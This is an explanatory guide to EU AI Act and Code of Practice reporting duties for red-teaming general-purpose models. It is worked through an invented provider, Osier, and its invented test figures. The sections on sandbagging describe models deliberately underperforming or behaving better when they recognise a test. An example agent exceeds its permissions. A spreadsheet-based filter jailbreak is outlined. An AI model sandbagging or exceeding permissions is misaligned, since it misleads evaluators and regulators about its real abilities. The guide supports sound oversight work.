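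A provider should therefore investigate a serious violation rather than dismiss it as play-acting, although Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that violations may be less frequent in real use. If the model behaved well in a test that it recognised as a test, the provider should be cautious about assuming that it will behave as well in real use. Recital (g) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* stresses the precautionary principle where the scientific data are too limited or poor for a complete assessment.

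### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging undermines the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The statistics of repeated attempts assume that the model is trying to succeed each time. If it deliberately fails the same hacking challenge 300 times, the upper bound of 1% applies only to its success rate while it is holding back. More failed attempts would lower the bound without bringing it any closer to the model's real ability.

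Evidence that models sandbag, or deliberately underperform on evaluations, has grown. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reported the AI Security Institute's December 2025 findings that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but that there was no evidence yet of them trying to do so spontaneously. Brazilek and Ornament's *Plan B for Alignment* (2026), from November, cites results in which language models did worse on evaluations that seemed to be about safety than on those that seemed to be about capability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but lists as limitations of that assessment that such capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than the company believes.

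Sandbagging most threatens Osier's decision on cyber offence, which depends on Osier 4 being below the risk tier. To support that finding, its testers read the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate failure, present the same challenges as ordinary programming work, and fine-tune a copy on correct solutions to similar problems. If the copy scores much higher, the original may have failed deliberately, or the training may have given the copy new abilities. Either way, Osier can't use the original score alone to show that the model is below the tier. Sandbagging is less of a threat to the biology decision, because Osier already assumes that the model would be dangerous without its safeguards.

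## What the AI Office must be given, and when

When Osier finishes testing Osier 4, it will have tens of thousands of logged attacks, the biologists' grades, the results of its capability tests and a list of weaknesses its engineers have fixed. Osier must send some of this material to the AI Office by the day of release and keep the rest in case the Office asks for it.

The AI Act binds all providers of models with systemic risk, but mostly requires them to have documents ready. Signatories to the Code also promise to send the AI Office a Framework and a Model Report without being asked.

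### What the Act requires of every provider

Under the current text of the Act, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, providers of general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation must cover how they tested the model and what they found. They must give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request.

The minimum contents are in the European Union's *Annex XI*. Section 1 of the annex applies to all providers and covers matters such as the model's architecture, training data and energy use. Section 2 adds three items for models with systemic risk:

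1. a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying the model's limitations
2. where applicable, a detailed description of the measures for internal or external adversarial testing, and of adaptations to the model such as fine-tuning
3. where applicable, a detailed description of how the software components fit together

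Osier's attack success rates belong under the first item, and a description of how it organised the red team belongs under the second. The third would show where its biology filter sits between the user and the model. Article 55 makes adversarial testing compulsory, so a provider can't rely on the words "where applicable" to leave it out. Those words do allow a provider that used only its own staff to omit external testing.

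Annex XI doesn't mention transcripts, sample sizes or the reasons for releasing the model, so two providers could comply with it while giving the AI Office very different amounts of detail. The Commission can amend the annex as the technology develops.

The duty to draw up the documentation applies from the start, so a provider that waits for a request before it starts writing is already in breach. According to Mätzler, the AI Office's first requests for information showed that it expected providers to have drafted the necessary documents by then.

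Signatories need to write the Section 2 material only once. The transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025) refers them to Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security chapter, which requires similar but fuller records.

Providers that haven't signed the Code don't have to give the AI Office a Model Report, but the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page lists their reports on how they intend to comply among the documents that providers should submit. A non-signatory would probably struggle to make a convincing case without much of the evidence that a Model Report contains.

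The table lists the main documents that bear on red-teaming.

| Item | Source | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including test results and adversarial testing | Act, Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI | AI Office and national authorities | Always up to date; sent on request |
| Evidence of other adequate means of compliance (non-signatories) | Act, Article 55(2) | Commission | No fixed date in Article 55 |
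| Serious incident reports | Act, Article 55(1)(c); Code, Measure 9.3 | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; signatories normally send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Framework and its updates | Code, Measure 1.4 | AI Office | Within five business days of internal approval |
| Model Report | Code, Measures 7.1 to 7.5 and 7.7 | AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
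| Updated Model Report | Code, Measures 7.6 and 7.7 | AI Office | Within five business days of internal approval; normally at least every six months for the most capable models |
| Detailed records of tests and safeguards | Code, Measure 10.1 | AI Office | On request, for at least ten years after release |
| Summaries of the Framework and Model Report | Code, Measure 10.2 | Public | No fixed date; only where necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk |

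A successful jailbreak in a red-team test is not in itself a serious incident, because nobody has suffered harm. But testing can cause an incident if an agent attacks a real system outside the test. If the attack led to a serious cybersecurity breach, a signatory would have five days from learning of its model's involvement to send the first report.

### The Framework comes first

The AI Office needs the Framework to judge whether a provider followed its own rules. Osier's Framework includes trigger points, risk tiers, safeguards and an estimate of when Osier will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far.

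A signatory must approve its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before release. Osier already has a Framework from its work on Osier 3. If it changes the biology tier while testing Osier 4, it must send the AI Office the new version of the Framework.

The chapter's lead drafters, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, also included an assessment, carried out at least once a year, in which signatories record any times they did not follow their Framework, and why. For example, it should show if a team stopped attacking a safeguard after 2,000 hours when the Framework required 3,000. But Measure 1.4 covers only the Framework and its updates, so the AI Office would apparently have to ask for this assessment.

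### The reasons for releasing the model

The Model Report covers one model, or several if the provider can't explain the models' assessments separately. Measure 7.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the report to contain a detailed justification of why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins.

For cyber offence, Osier would explain how it arrived at 5.4 hours, including the safety margin, against a threshold of eight. For biology, it would state that the model is dangerous without safeguards and explain why it believes the safeguards are strong enough.

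The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would fail. Osier can state the cyber condition precisely. If a later test measured 4.5 hours, the same margin would raise the result to 8.1 hours, above the threshold. For biology, the conditions should include someone finding a universal jailbreak, or criminals regularly passing the identity check for biologists.

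Osier has good reason to be specific about the conditions that would undermine its justification, because if one of them comes true, that is one of the Code's grounds for updating the report. If Osier wrote only "a major change in risk", its managers could argue about whether almost any event qualified.

Finally, Measure 7.2 covers how the company made the decision, including whether and how independent external evaluators influenced it. If Osier's outside biologists advised a month's delay and management released the model anyway, the AI Office should be able to learn that from the report.

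### What the Model Report must contain about the red-teaming

Measure 7.3 requires "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". A provider therefore can't report only its best run, although it still has to decide which results are relevant.

The jailbreak that used large spreadsheets is a good test of that word. Osier's engineers fixed the filter before release, but the finding still shows that the filter once had a serious gap and that an automated sweep of 40,000 attacks produced only faint signs of it. Osier should report both the original finding and the retest, because an official who saw only the retest would overestimate how reliable the safeguards were.

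For each evaluation, the report must describe how the provider conducted it, what tests and tasks it used, how it scored them and how it elicited the model's abilities. For the main biology test, this means the hours spent, how the testers accessed the model, the 60 requests and the rule for counting an answer as a success. For the cyber test, the description must include the tools and scaffolding that Osier gave the model.

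The provider must also compare scores across model versions and test settings, and with human performance where applicable. These comparisons can reveal a more worrying result than the overall score. In the earlier example, Osier 4 exceeded its permissions in 0.2% of agent runs overall, but in 1.8% of those where it didn't seem to recognise a test.

The provider must also compare the risk with all safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. For Osier 4, the gap would be large in biology and much smaller in cyber offence. The AI Office could then see where the case for release depends on the safeguards, and therefore where the red-teaming should have been most thorough.

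Several other parts of the report help a reader interpret the attacks. Measure 7.1 covers the system prompt and the topics on which the provider wants the model to refuse, which help show what should count as a failure. Measure 7.3 also covers the access and resources that testers had, and the limitations of each safeguard. For example, the Code notes that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make such behaviour harder to identify later. Under Measure 7.5, a provider should disclose changes that affect how well safeguards can be assessed, for instance if the model's written reasoning becomes harder to follow.

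### Why five random samples are not enough

The Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples let the AI Office judge what happened without relying entirely on the provider's scores.

Five samples are good for finding common problems. If a software fault spoiled 60% of the runs, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of the five showed it. They are very poor for finding rare successes. If 1% of attempts succeed, the chance that five independent random samples include a success is:

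1 − (1 − 0.01)^5 ≈ 4.9%

If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, the AI Office would see only failures in five random samples about 19 times out of 20. It would need 299 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Osier's first automated sweep was an even harder case. Twelve of its 40,000 attacks got a partial answer, so five samples would include one of them only about 0.15% of the time. Those answers led the testers to the spreadsheet jailbreak, the most important finding of the exercise.

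Under the Code, the signatory must also provide a "sufficiently large number" of random samples if the AI Office asks. It must also provide any *trajectories* (full records of a model's steps through a task or conversation) that materially inform the understanding of a systemic risk, whether or not they were in the random sample.

Asking for more samples would not have solved the problem with the sweep, because even 300 would have had only about a 9% chance of including any of the 12 partial answers. The AI Office would depend on Osier to pick out and send the important trajectories.

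Osier decides what is "material", so it needs a rule it can defend. It treats an attack as material if it led to a change in a safeguard, a severity rating or a risk estimate. It also includes all ten agent-test runs in which Osier 4 exceeded its permissions, and failures that reveal something about the test, such as a run in which the model seems to have underperformed on purpose.

The Code doesn't define where one evaluation ends and the next begins. Osier could count the whole biology campaign as one evaluation and send five samples, or count the automated sweep, human exploration, automated variations and retest as four evaluations and send 20. The second approach is more useful because five conversations drawn from the whole campaign would almost certainly all come from the automated attacks, which vastly outnumber the human ones.

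### Reports from outside testers

Under Measure 7.4, the Model Report must include any available reports from independent external evaluators and outside security reviewers. Including a report doesn't mean the provider agrees with it. The provider must also explain its choice of external evaluator or, if it didn't use one, why the Code allowed that.

The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, and the provider has to respect existing confidentiality obligations. A provider could therefore agree to a contract so restrictive that the evaluator's report never reaches the AI Office. Measure 7.3 would still require the provider to report all relevant results, including those from outside evaluators, but the AI Office would then get the provider's account of the finding instead of the evaluator's. Osier can avoid this problem by including in every testing contract permission to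 share the full report with the AI Office.

The provider can describe the access and resources that outside evaluators had, or arrange for the evaluators to send this information directly to the AI Office at the same time as the Model Report. Having the evaluators send it is useful if they and the provider might disagree, for example about whether the evaluators had four full weeks to test or spent the first week waiting for working accounts.

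### Delivery on release day

Osier plans to release Osier 4 on Monday 12 April 2027. Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office must have access to the Model Report by then. The Code doesn't require a waiting period or the Office's approval before release, so the Office could receive the report on the morning of the launch.

A signatory may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory sends an interim report without delay. For Osier, the extended deadline would be 3 May. The extension applies only to delivery, so Osier must still complete the full risk assessment, including the red-teaming, before release.

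The interim report needs to contain only the reasons for release and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The test results, samples and descriptions of safeguards can be submitted later. The public could therefore be using a model for up to three weeks while the AI Office has the provider's argument that it is safe but little of the evidence.

### When the report needs an update

Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update the Model Report on the same grounds that require a new full assessment. The Code's examples also include a material change in how people use the model and a near miss involving it or a similar model. If researchers published a new kind of jailbreak in June 2027 that defeated filters like Osier's, Osier might need to update its report even though Osier 4 had not changed.

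The signatory should finish the update within a reasonable time after learning of the problem. It has five business days from internal approval to give the AI Office access to the updated report. If the signatory triggers the update by deliberately changing the model, it must have the report ready before releasing the change.

For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if:

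- the model's capabilities, tendencies and *affordances* (what its tools and permissions allow it to do) have not changed since the last report
- it will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month
- the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer for every identified systemic risk

OpenAI, a signatory, has turned this into company policy in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, with some looser wording. It commits to *determining* every six months whether its most capable models need an update. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. The Code's exception does not include the word "materially", and it also requires the model's tendencies and affordances to be unchanged.

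The difference could matter to a red team if further training makes a model slightly easier to jailbreak without making it more capable. Under the Code, this exception to the six-month rule would not apply, because the model's tendencies have changed. Under OpenAI's wording, the company could conclude that no routine update was necessary. OpenAI also promises an update whenever something materially undermines its basis for accepting the risks, so the gap concerns smaller changes. Regular reports are useful for catching these, because several small changes can add up before anyone considers one serious.

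Every updated report needs a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why. Osier 3.1, a minor update, probably doesn't need a new report, since Osier's justification still holds. Osier records that decision and adds the version to its next report. GovAI notes that outsiders can see little of how providers monitor and respond to emerging biological risk findings before and after release, so even a short record of such a decision could be useful to the AI Office.

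### Records to keep for ten years

Measure 10.1 requires detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into products, its evaluations and its safeguards. The signatory must keep this documentation for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. Osier must therefore be able to explain its tests of Osier 4 until at least April 2037, by which time most of the people who ran them may have left.

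The signatory must also keep track of its main decisions about systemic risk and its reasons for choosing particular methods. It doesn't have to store all this in one place, and can compile it when the AI Office asks. For Osier, this covers the estimates it used to divide its testing budget and its reasons for restarting the 3,000-hour count.

The ten-year rule doesn't mention raw transcripts. But the Code puts no time limit on the AI Office's right to ask for further random samples, and a signatory can't supply them if it has deleted the logs. The safest course is to keep the transcripts for the same ten years. If a developer doesn't log its outside partners' inputs or the model's outputs, as in the arrangement described earlier, the contract should require the partners to keep those records and supply samples from them.

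How long to keep a record is a separate question from how detailed it needs to be and how to make it checkable. But a ten-year-old transcript is of little use if nobody recorded which model version produced it.

### Trade secrets and dangerous findings

The AI Office's copy of a Model Report may contain the provider's trade secrets and a list of ways to defeat the model's safeguards. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of such information. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it, so the provider may have to keep its records longer than the Commission keeps its copy.

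Under Article 78, people outside the EU institutions may still see the material. The Commission and member states can share confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries that have agreed to protect it, and can still issue warnings about risks.

If the Commission opens proceedings that may lead to a fine, the provider under investigation has a right to see the case file, which may include documents from other companies or outside testers. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) limits this access. The provider gets the documents cited in the preliminary findings, with confidential passages blacked out. Normally, only a limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the unredacted file, and they may not pass on its contents.

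The Commission can ask whoever wrote a document to mark the confidential passages, justify each one and supply a redacted version. If they don't respond, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. Osier therefore marks its trade secrets and working attack methods while writing the report, when the testers can still explain why each passage is sensitive.

Osier can't remove those passages from the version for the AI Office. Measure 7.7 allows redactions only where national security laws that bind the signatory require them, for instance if a government has classified the results of a test on nuclear weapons. The Code contains no exception for findings that are dangerous, embarrassing or commercially sensitive.

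Providers must submit documents through EU SEND, a platform that the Commission says protects their confidentiality, integrity and authenticity. Osier puts the successful biology attacks in a separate file, so that an official who needs only the cyber results doesn't have to open it. Before the launch, Osier also asks whether the AI Office wants extra protection for this file. Measure 7.7 requires "access" to the report through a sufficiently secure channel, which the Office can specify. This may allow officials to read the most dangerous transcripts in a secure room instead of receiving a copy.

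### What the public sees

Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary of a Model Report must include a high-level description of the assessment results and the safeguards. Signatories can remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a Model Report summary for a similarly safe or safer model.

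Osier could tell the public that its testers found a serious weakness in the biology filter, that engineers repaired it, and that another 3,000 hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak. It would leave out the file type and the size at which the filter failed, because other companies' filters may have the same fault.

The signatory makes the first judgement about whether publication is necessary, so this measure may give outside researchers very little. Some companies publish more for other reasons. OpenAI, for example, releases details of its assessments in system cards when it launches a model. The Code doesn't require a system card to contain all relevant results or five random samples from each evaluation, so it may not match what the AI Office received.

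### Smaller companies

Small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-caps may reduce the detail in their Model Reports only "to the extent necessary" to reflect their size and capacity. A company with 40 employees could describe its scoring method in a paragraph instead of ten pages, but it would struggle to justify leaving out the five samples, because copying them from a log takes minutes.

The allowance also applies only to the Model Report. Section 2 of Annex XI contains no reduction for small companies. The closest provision, in Section 1, requires information appropriate to "the size and risk profile of the model", which refers to the size of the model, not the company.

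## Writing a red-team record that a regulator can check

Suppose Osier's entire entry for its main biology test were "Extensive red-teaming found no major issues." An official at the AI Office could check almost nothing in it. "Extensive" could mean 3,000 hours or one afternoon. The official would also not know which version of the model the testers attacked, whether any of them could recognise a dangerous answer, or how bad a problem had to be before Osier called it "major".

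The sentence could also be honest and still badly misleading. An employee who wrote it just after Osier's first automated sweep would have believed it, but the testers found the spreadsheet jailbreak soon afterward.

The Code requires much more than this, but it has no standard form for describing a red-team test. Osier has to design its own.

### The charge of "security theater"

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six early exercises on systems such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and Anthropic's first Claude models, and found no common standard for what to disclose. Organisations published examples of harmful behaviour in only half the cases. They usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers, but not what their expert teams cost.

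The researchers thought that companies could use red-teaming effectively in private. But they argued that treating it as the answer to every regulatory worry "verges on security theater", meaning visible precautions that reassure people without protecting them much. They proposed questions to answer before, during and after an exercise, including how much risk is acceptable, what blind spots the team might have, and how to judge whether a fix worked.

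*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also argued that red-teaming still focused too narrowly on technical flaws in models. That criticism applies to Osier's scheme for vetted biologists, where the weakest point may be the identity check rather than the model.

### Osier's record

The table shows Osier's record of the main biology test and, for each field, the question it helps an official answer. All the figures are invented.

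| Field | Question for the regulator | Osier's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario and attacker | Does the test address a serious risk and a realistic attacker? | Biological weapon; one novice with €25,000 and six months, who can copy or buy jailbreaks |
| Version and safeguards | Did Osier test what it is releasing? | Osier 4, build 4.0.17, with biology filter 2.3. Same as the release version, except that testers received warnings instead of account bans |
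| Access, tools and budget | Could the testers do at least as much as the attacker? | Public chatbot and API, plus a program for varying attacks. 3,000 hours of work, costing €300,000, and €40,000 of computation |
| Testers' expertise | Could they find a jailbreak and recognise a dangerous answer? | 20 red-teamers, six of them new to jailbreaking; four biologists with PhDs. None owns Osier shares |
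| Methods and settings | Could another team repeat the test? | Conversations of up to 200 turns, with files and images, in four languages, at the highest reasoning setting. Both briefings attached |
| Attempt and success | What do the numbers count? | Attempt: one conversation about one request. Success: one method gets answers at least 80% as useful as the helpful-only version's to 45 of 60 requests. Osier fixed both definitions on 11 January, before testing began |
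| All attempts | Did Osier leave out inconvenient results? | 9,200 conversations, all logged. A software fault spoiled another 140, which Osier lists separately |
| Judge and its errors | How reliable are the verdicts? | In a check by the biologists, the automated judge flagged 80 of 100 dangerous answers and 10 of 500 harmless ones |
| Results and uncertainty | What happened, and how sure is Osier? | No universal jailbreak. 47 confirmed useful answers, covering nine requests; the best single method answered six. Upper bound: one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, if the chance is the same every hour |
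| Serious findings | What was the worst weakness? | Before the final 3,000 hours, a method using large spreadsheets got useful answers to 22 requests. Osier rated it "high"; the outside biologists rated it "critical" |
| Fixes and retests | Did Osier fix the cause? | The filter now reads whole files. None of 400 variations still works, including 133 that the engineers never saw. Harmless questions answered: 97%, down from 98% |
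| What Osier did not test | Where might an attacker still succeed? | Human attacks in the other 20 official EU languages; conversations of more than 200 turns; attacks spread over several accounts |
| Why testing stopped | Did evidence, money or the launch date decide? | The team reached the 3,000 hours set in January. A new method that answered more than ten requests would have added 500 hours. The product team asked to stop at 2,400; the head of safety refused |
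| Effect on the release | Did the test make any difference? | Restarting the count after the spreadsheet fix moved the launch from 22 March to 12 April. Managers had two weeks to study the final results |

The one-sentence entry answers at most one of these questions, the one about results, and does so without defining a "major issue".

The definition of success needs a date because a provider could otherwise choose it to suit the results. Even a dated definition can leave a serious finding unreported. The spreadsheet method got the model to answer 22 requests, well short of the 45 required for a universal jailbreak, so Osier could truthfully have reported throughout that it had found none. The separate field for serious findings prevents such omissions.

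People can also disagree about whether a jailbreak happened. Soon after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that the company denied it was a real jailbreak. An official can settle such a dispute only if the provider defined beforehand what counts as a successful jailbreak.

A model's name isn't enough to identify the version that the testers attacked. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A red-team result for Fable could be seriously wrong for Mythos. Safeguards also change over time, so Osier records the versions of both its filter and the model.

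An official can use the judge's error rates to check Osier's arithmetic. The judge flagged 230 of the 9,200 conversations, which implies about 59 useful answers in total, given the error rates in the table. The biologists read all 230 and confirmed 47, so the judge probably missed about 12 others. Osier includes this estimate because the missed answers might be responses to requests that seem safe in the results.

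The 3,000 hours include only the time testers spent working, not the time penalties for simulated account bans. If Osier counted the penalties, it could reach its target partly with hours that nobody had worked.

### A reporting standard for benchmarks

Osier borrowed several of its fields from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. Twenty-three experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies advised on its development. Its 28 criteria cover how a test relates to a threat, how it was built and graded, how the model's abilities were elicited, how the model performed, how that compares with human performance, and how the results were interpreted. A report gets one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

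The standard calls for precise facts because vague questions tend to get vague answers. For example, a company is asked whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than how it developed the test. All the information must be in one document, so a company gets no credit for a detail that appears only in someone else's paper.

The first version covers benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that it is not sufficient for red-teaming. A benchmark has a fixed list of questions, so nobody has to explain why testing stopped or which attacks the team never tried. But many of the criteria also suit a red-team record. Companies should name the exact model version, state which safeguards were active and report how often graders agreed. They should also describe any notable disagreement about the results and say how long they had to interpret the results before release. Osier's record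 therefore includes the outside biologists' higher severity rating and the two weeks that managers had to interpret the results.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three of the most detailed model reports of spring 2025, those on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria counted, at least one report complied at least partly. No report met the other seven. None included an example question, full details of the elicitation or a concrete result that would have proved its conclusion wrong.

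A test's settings can change how two models compare. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a set of virology questions in a format with one correct choice per question, which suggested that o3 was no better. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models in a harder format that required them to find every correct choice. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden the improvement because both models had reached the highest score it could usefully measure.

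STREAM assesses only the quality of reporting, so a company could meet every criterion while describing a poor test, although readers would then have the information to recognise that it was poor.

### Comparing companies and explaining decisions

The AI Office also has to compare one provider's record with another's. In its October 2026 report on biological risk under the AI Act, GovAI makes nine recommendations and treats five as priorities. GovAI says providers should link thresholds to named responses, report uplift in a standard format, evaluate special-access schemes for trusted users, report how well their safeguards hold up against biological misuse, and set up post-release monitoring, escalation and incident reporting.

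Two of these would change Osier's paperwork, which would need a separate record for the vetted biologists' version and a field for what happens after release. In that field, Osier might write that its duty team will try to reproduce any reported universal jailbreak within 24 hours, and that the head of safety can suspend biology answers while engineers work on a fix.

Some of GovAI's recommendations depend on the AI Office issuing guidance or revising the Code. A common format is the clearest example, because no provider can impose one on its competitors. Until a common format exists, a provider can at least publish its definitions and raw counts so that others can recalculate its rates.

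Martino Lena is more concerned with judgements that companies present as technical details or don't report as decisions at all. Her examples include what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She also cites OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra after finding that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI relied on the model's alignment as the main safeguard. In her view, better science alone would not have settled whether that was acceptable.

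Deciding when to stop a red-team test is a similar judgement. No experiment can prove that 3,000 hours is enough and 2,400 is not, but an official can still learn a lot from who made the decision, when, and who disagreed. If Osier had set the target in March, after 2,400 hours with few or no findings, the same number of hours would deserve less trust.

Martino Lena's proposed public list of such decisions could follow the stages of a model's life, and providers would state the principle behind each choice. The AI Office could then see, for instance, that one company always stops testing on the planned launch date while most others continue until new attacks stop working.

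A provider could still satisfy this requirement with an empty explanation, such as "we judged the testing to be sufficient". That would be harder if the provider had to say what result would have made it continue testing. Osier committed in advance to another 500 hours if a new method got answers to more than ten requests. The best method got answers to six, and an official can check both numbers against the logs.

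### What providers publish now

Providers already publish some of this information in their system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) is one of the more detailed examples. The table compares its main passages on jailbreaks and red-teaming with the fields in Osier's record.

| Fields | What OpenAI reports | What an official would still ask |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario and attacker | Three biological scenarios with different attackers and pathogens, whose details OpenAI shared only with selected outsiders; three kinds of catastrophic cyberattack | What skills and money does each attacker have? |
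| Version and safeguards | Stored jailbreaks tested the model alone; red-teamers attacked it together with its safeguards | Which versions of the model and filters did each team attack? |
| Access and budget | Much of the internal work used the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies. Outside testers learned which stage had blocked them. One part of the automated work took about 200,000 GPU-hours | How many hours did the outside testers work? |
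| Expertise | Four private organisations with experience of testing OpenAI's models | Who were they, and did they include biologists? |
| Definition of success | A serious jailbreak must get forbidden help without making the model much less capable | What were the cut-off scores? |
| Results | The model refused 97.3% of stored attacks on high-risk biology (95% interval: 95.6% to 98.7%). The four organisations found no jailbreak that met the criteria | How many attempts did they make, and how often was the judge wrong? |
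| Findings and fixes | Internal searches found new jailbreaks that gave help with developing exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations | How many were there, and did they still work afterwards? |
| Stopping | Testing continues after release | Why was the testing before release sufficient? |

An official would need to work out why OpenAI found new jailbreaks in its own searches when the four outside organisations found none that met OpenAI's criteria. The internal testers may have succeeded because they could read the model's reasoning, or their jailbreaks may have been too weak to meet the criteria. These explanations have different implications for the public, and the card doesn't show which is right.

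The biology results also depend on the definition of failure. On OpenAI's own test of severe biological requests, Astra gave safe responses 99.8% of the time. SecureBio tested a version with safeguards on its own set of requests and found that it refused 82.9% of those it should have refused. The figures don't contradict each other, because the tests used different questions and scoring rules. But a reader who saw only the first figure would be much more confident in the safeguards than one who saw both.

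OpenAI describes the safeguards section as a public summary of an internal report containing details that could help attackers. The gaps in the table therefore don't show what the AI Office has received.

The card also has a dated list of changes, including a correction to health results after OpenAI found a faulty test setup. A red-team record needs a similar list, so an official reading it years later can tell which figures the provider relied on when it released the model.

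According to SC Media, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 describes a public bug bounty with about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they found two that worked only on specific, simpler tasks. These figures imply an average of one attempt per 36 seconds of work, so many attempts were probably automated or very short. An official would want to know which, and how much the attempts differed, because 100,000 copies of a few attacks would be much weaker evidence than 100,000 different ones.

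In another test, the security company 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to create ransomware and failed. It attacked an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, protected by Fable 5's safeguards. That choice makes some sense, because Anthropic designed Fable 5 to hand over to Opus 4.8 when its filters detect a cyber request. But the result can't show what would happen if a request got past the filters and Fable 5 itself answered. A record that listed only "20 hours, no jailbreak" would omit this limitation.

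For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. What that result means depends on the severity scale and on how hard people looked for one. Anthropic's public framework for Fable's safeguards helps with part of the definition. It lists activities that both criminals and legitimate security professionals do, such as developing exploits, which Anthropic says it expects Fable 5 to block until the company can better control who has access. A reader can use the list to judge whether a reported jailbreak obtained something the safeguards were supposed to block.

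### Attackers, trade secrets and paperwork

A detailed record could help criminals, but some fields are much more dangerous than others. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the judge's error rate or the number of testers. A description of the spreadsheet method would be much more useful to them, and so would the list of what Osier did not test, because an attacker could start there. Osier can publish the harmless fields and share the dangerous ones only with the AI Office.

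For public reports, McCaslin and colleagues also suggest that a company can give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about them. Companies can also redact parts of an example. One of the paper's sample questions has the pathogen and the modification blacked out but keeps the structure of the task, so readers can still see how difficult it is. The AI Office needs the full version, so the way to address this objection for its copy is to handle it securely.

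The trade-secret objection is strongest for elicitation methods and automated attackers, which can be expensive to develop. An official can usually judge a test without the attacker's code. It is more useful to know what information the program could access, how many attempts it made and how many known weaknesses it found in a trial run. A provider that removes material from a public report should explain what kind. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for example, has a section on the scope of its redactions.

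Paperwork takes time that testers could spend attacking the model. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for STREAM, found that many needed only a few sentences, and supply a three-page template. Software can fill in version numbers, settings and attempt counts from the logs. Measuring the judge's errors takes work, but Osier needs those figures anyway to interpret its own results.

A record's length should also depend on the risk. For the minor update Osier 3.1, half a page is enough. It would cover the stored attacks and their results, the biologist's day of testing and the decision to keep the existing assessment.

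A harder problem is that people may become less candid. Feffer and colleagues' 2024 paper cites a warning from Wood and Duggan that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one may lead people to share less about vulnerabilities. A tester who expects a regulator to read every note may stop writing down vague suspicions like the one that led to the spreadsheet jailbreak. Osier therefore leaves the testers' weekly notes out of the record and includes a suspicion only after someone has investigated it or decided not to. The notes remain in the archive, where the AI Office could still ask for them, so this only reduces the problem.

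A company can also fill in every field dishonestly. McCaslin and colleagues point to Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. Detail makes such deception harder, because the hours in the record have to match the testers' payslips, the 9,200 conversations have to exist in the logs, and the dates have to fit the history of the filter's code. To find a mismatch, an official needs access to those sources and has to compare them with the record.

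## Outside evaluators and the AI Office's own checks

Osier's records are more convincing if someone outside the company has checked them. Before a release, external testers do most of this checking, and the provider chooses and often pays them. The AI Office can also run its own investigations, under legal powers that took effect in August 2026.

### When a signatory needs outside testers

The Act allows a company's own staff to do all of the red-teaming. Appendix 3.5 of the *Code of Practice* (2025) requires signatories to also have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, alongside their own team, with two exceptions.

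The first exception covers a model that is similarly safe or safer for that risk, so Osier needs no outside testers for its minor update, Osier 3.1. The second covers a signatory that started looking early and still found nobody suitable. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. A signatory that uses the second exception must treat the missing tests as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If Osier found nobody to test its biology safeguards, it might release Osier 4 only to vetted users at first.

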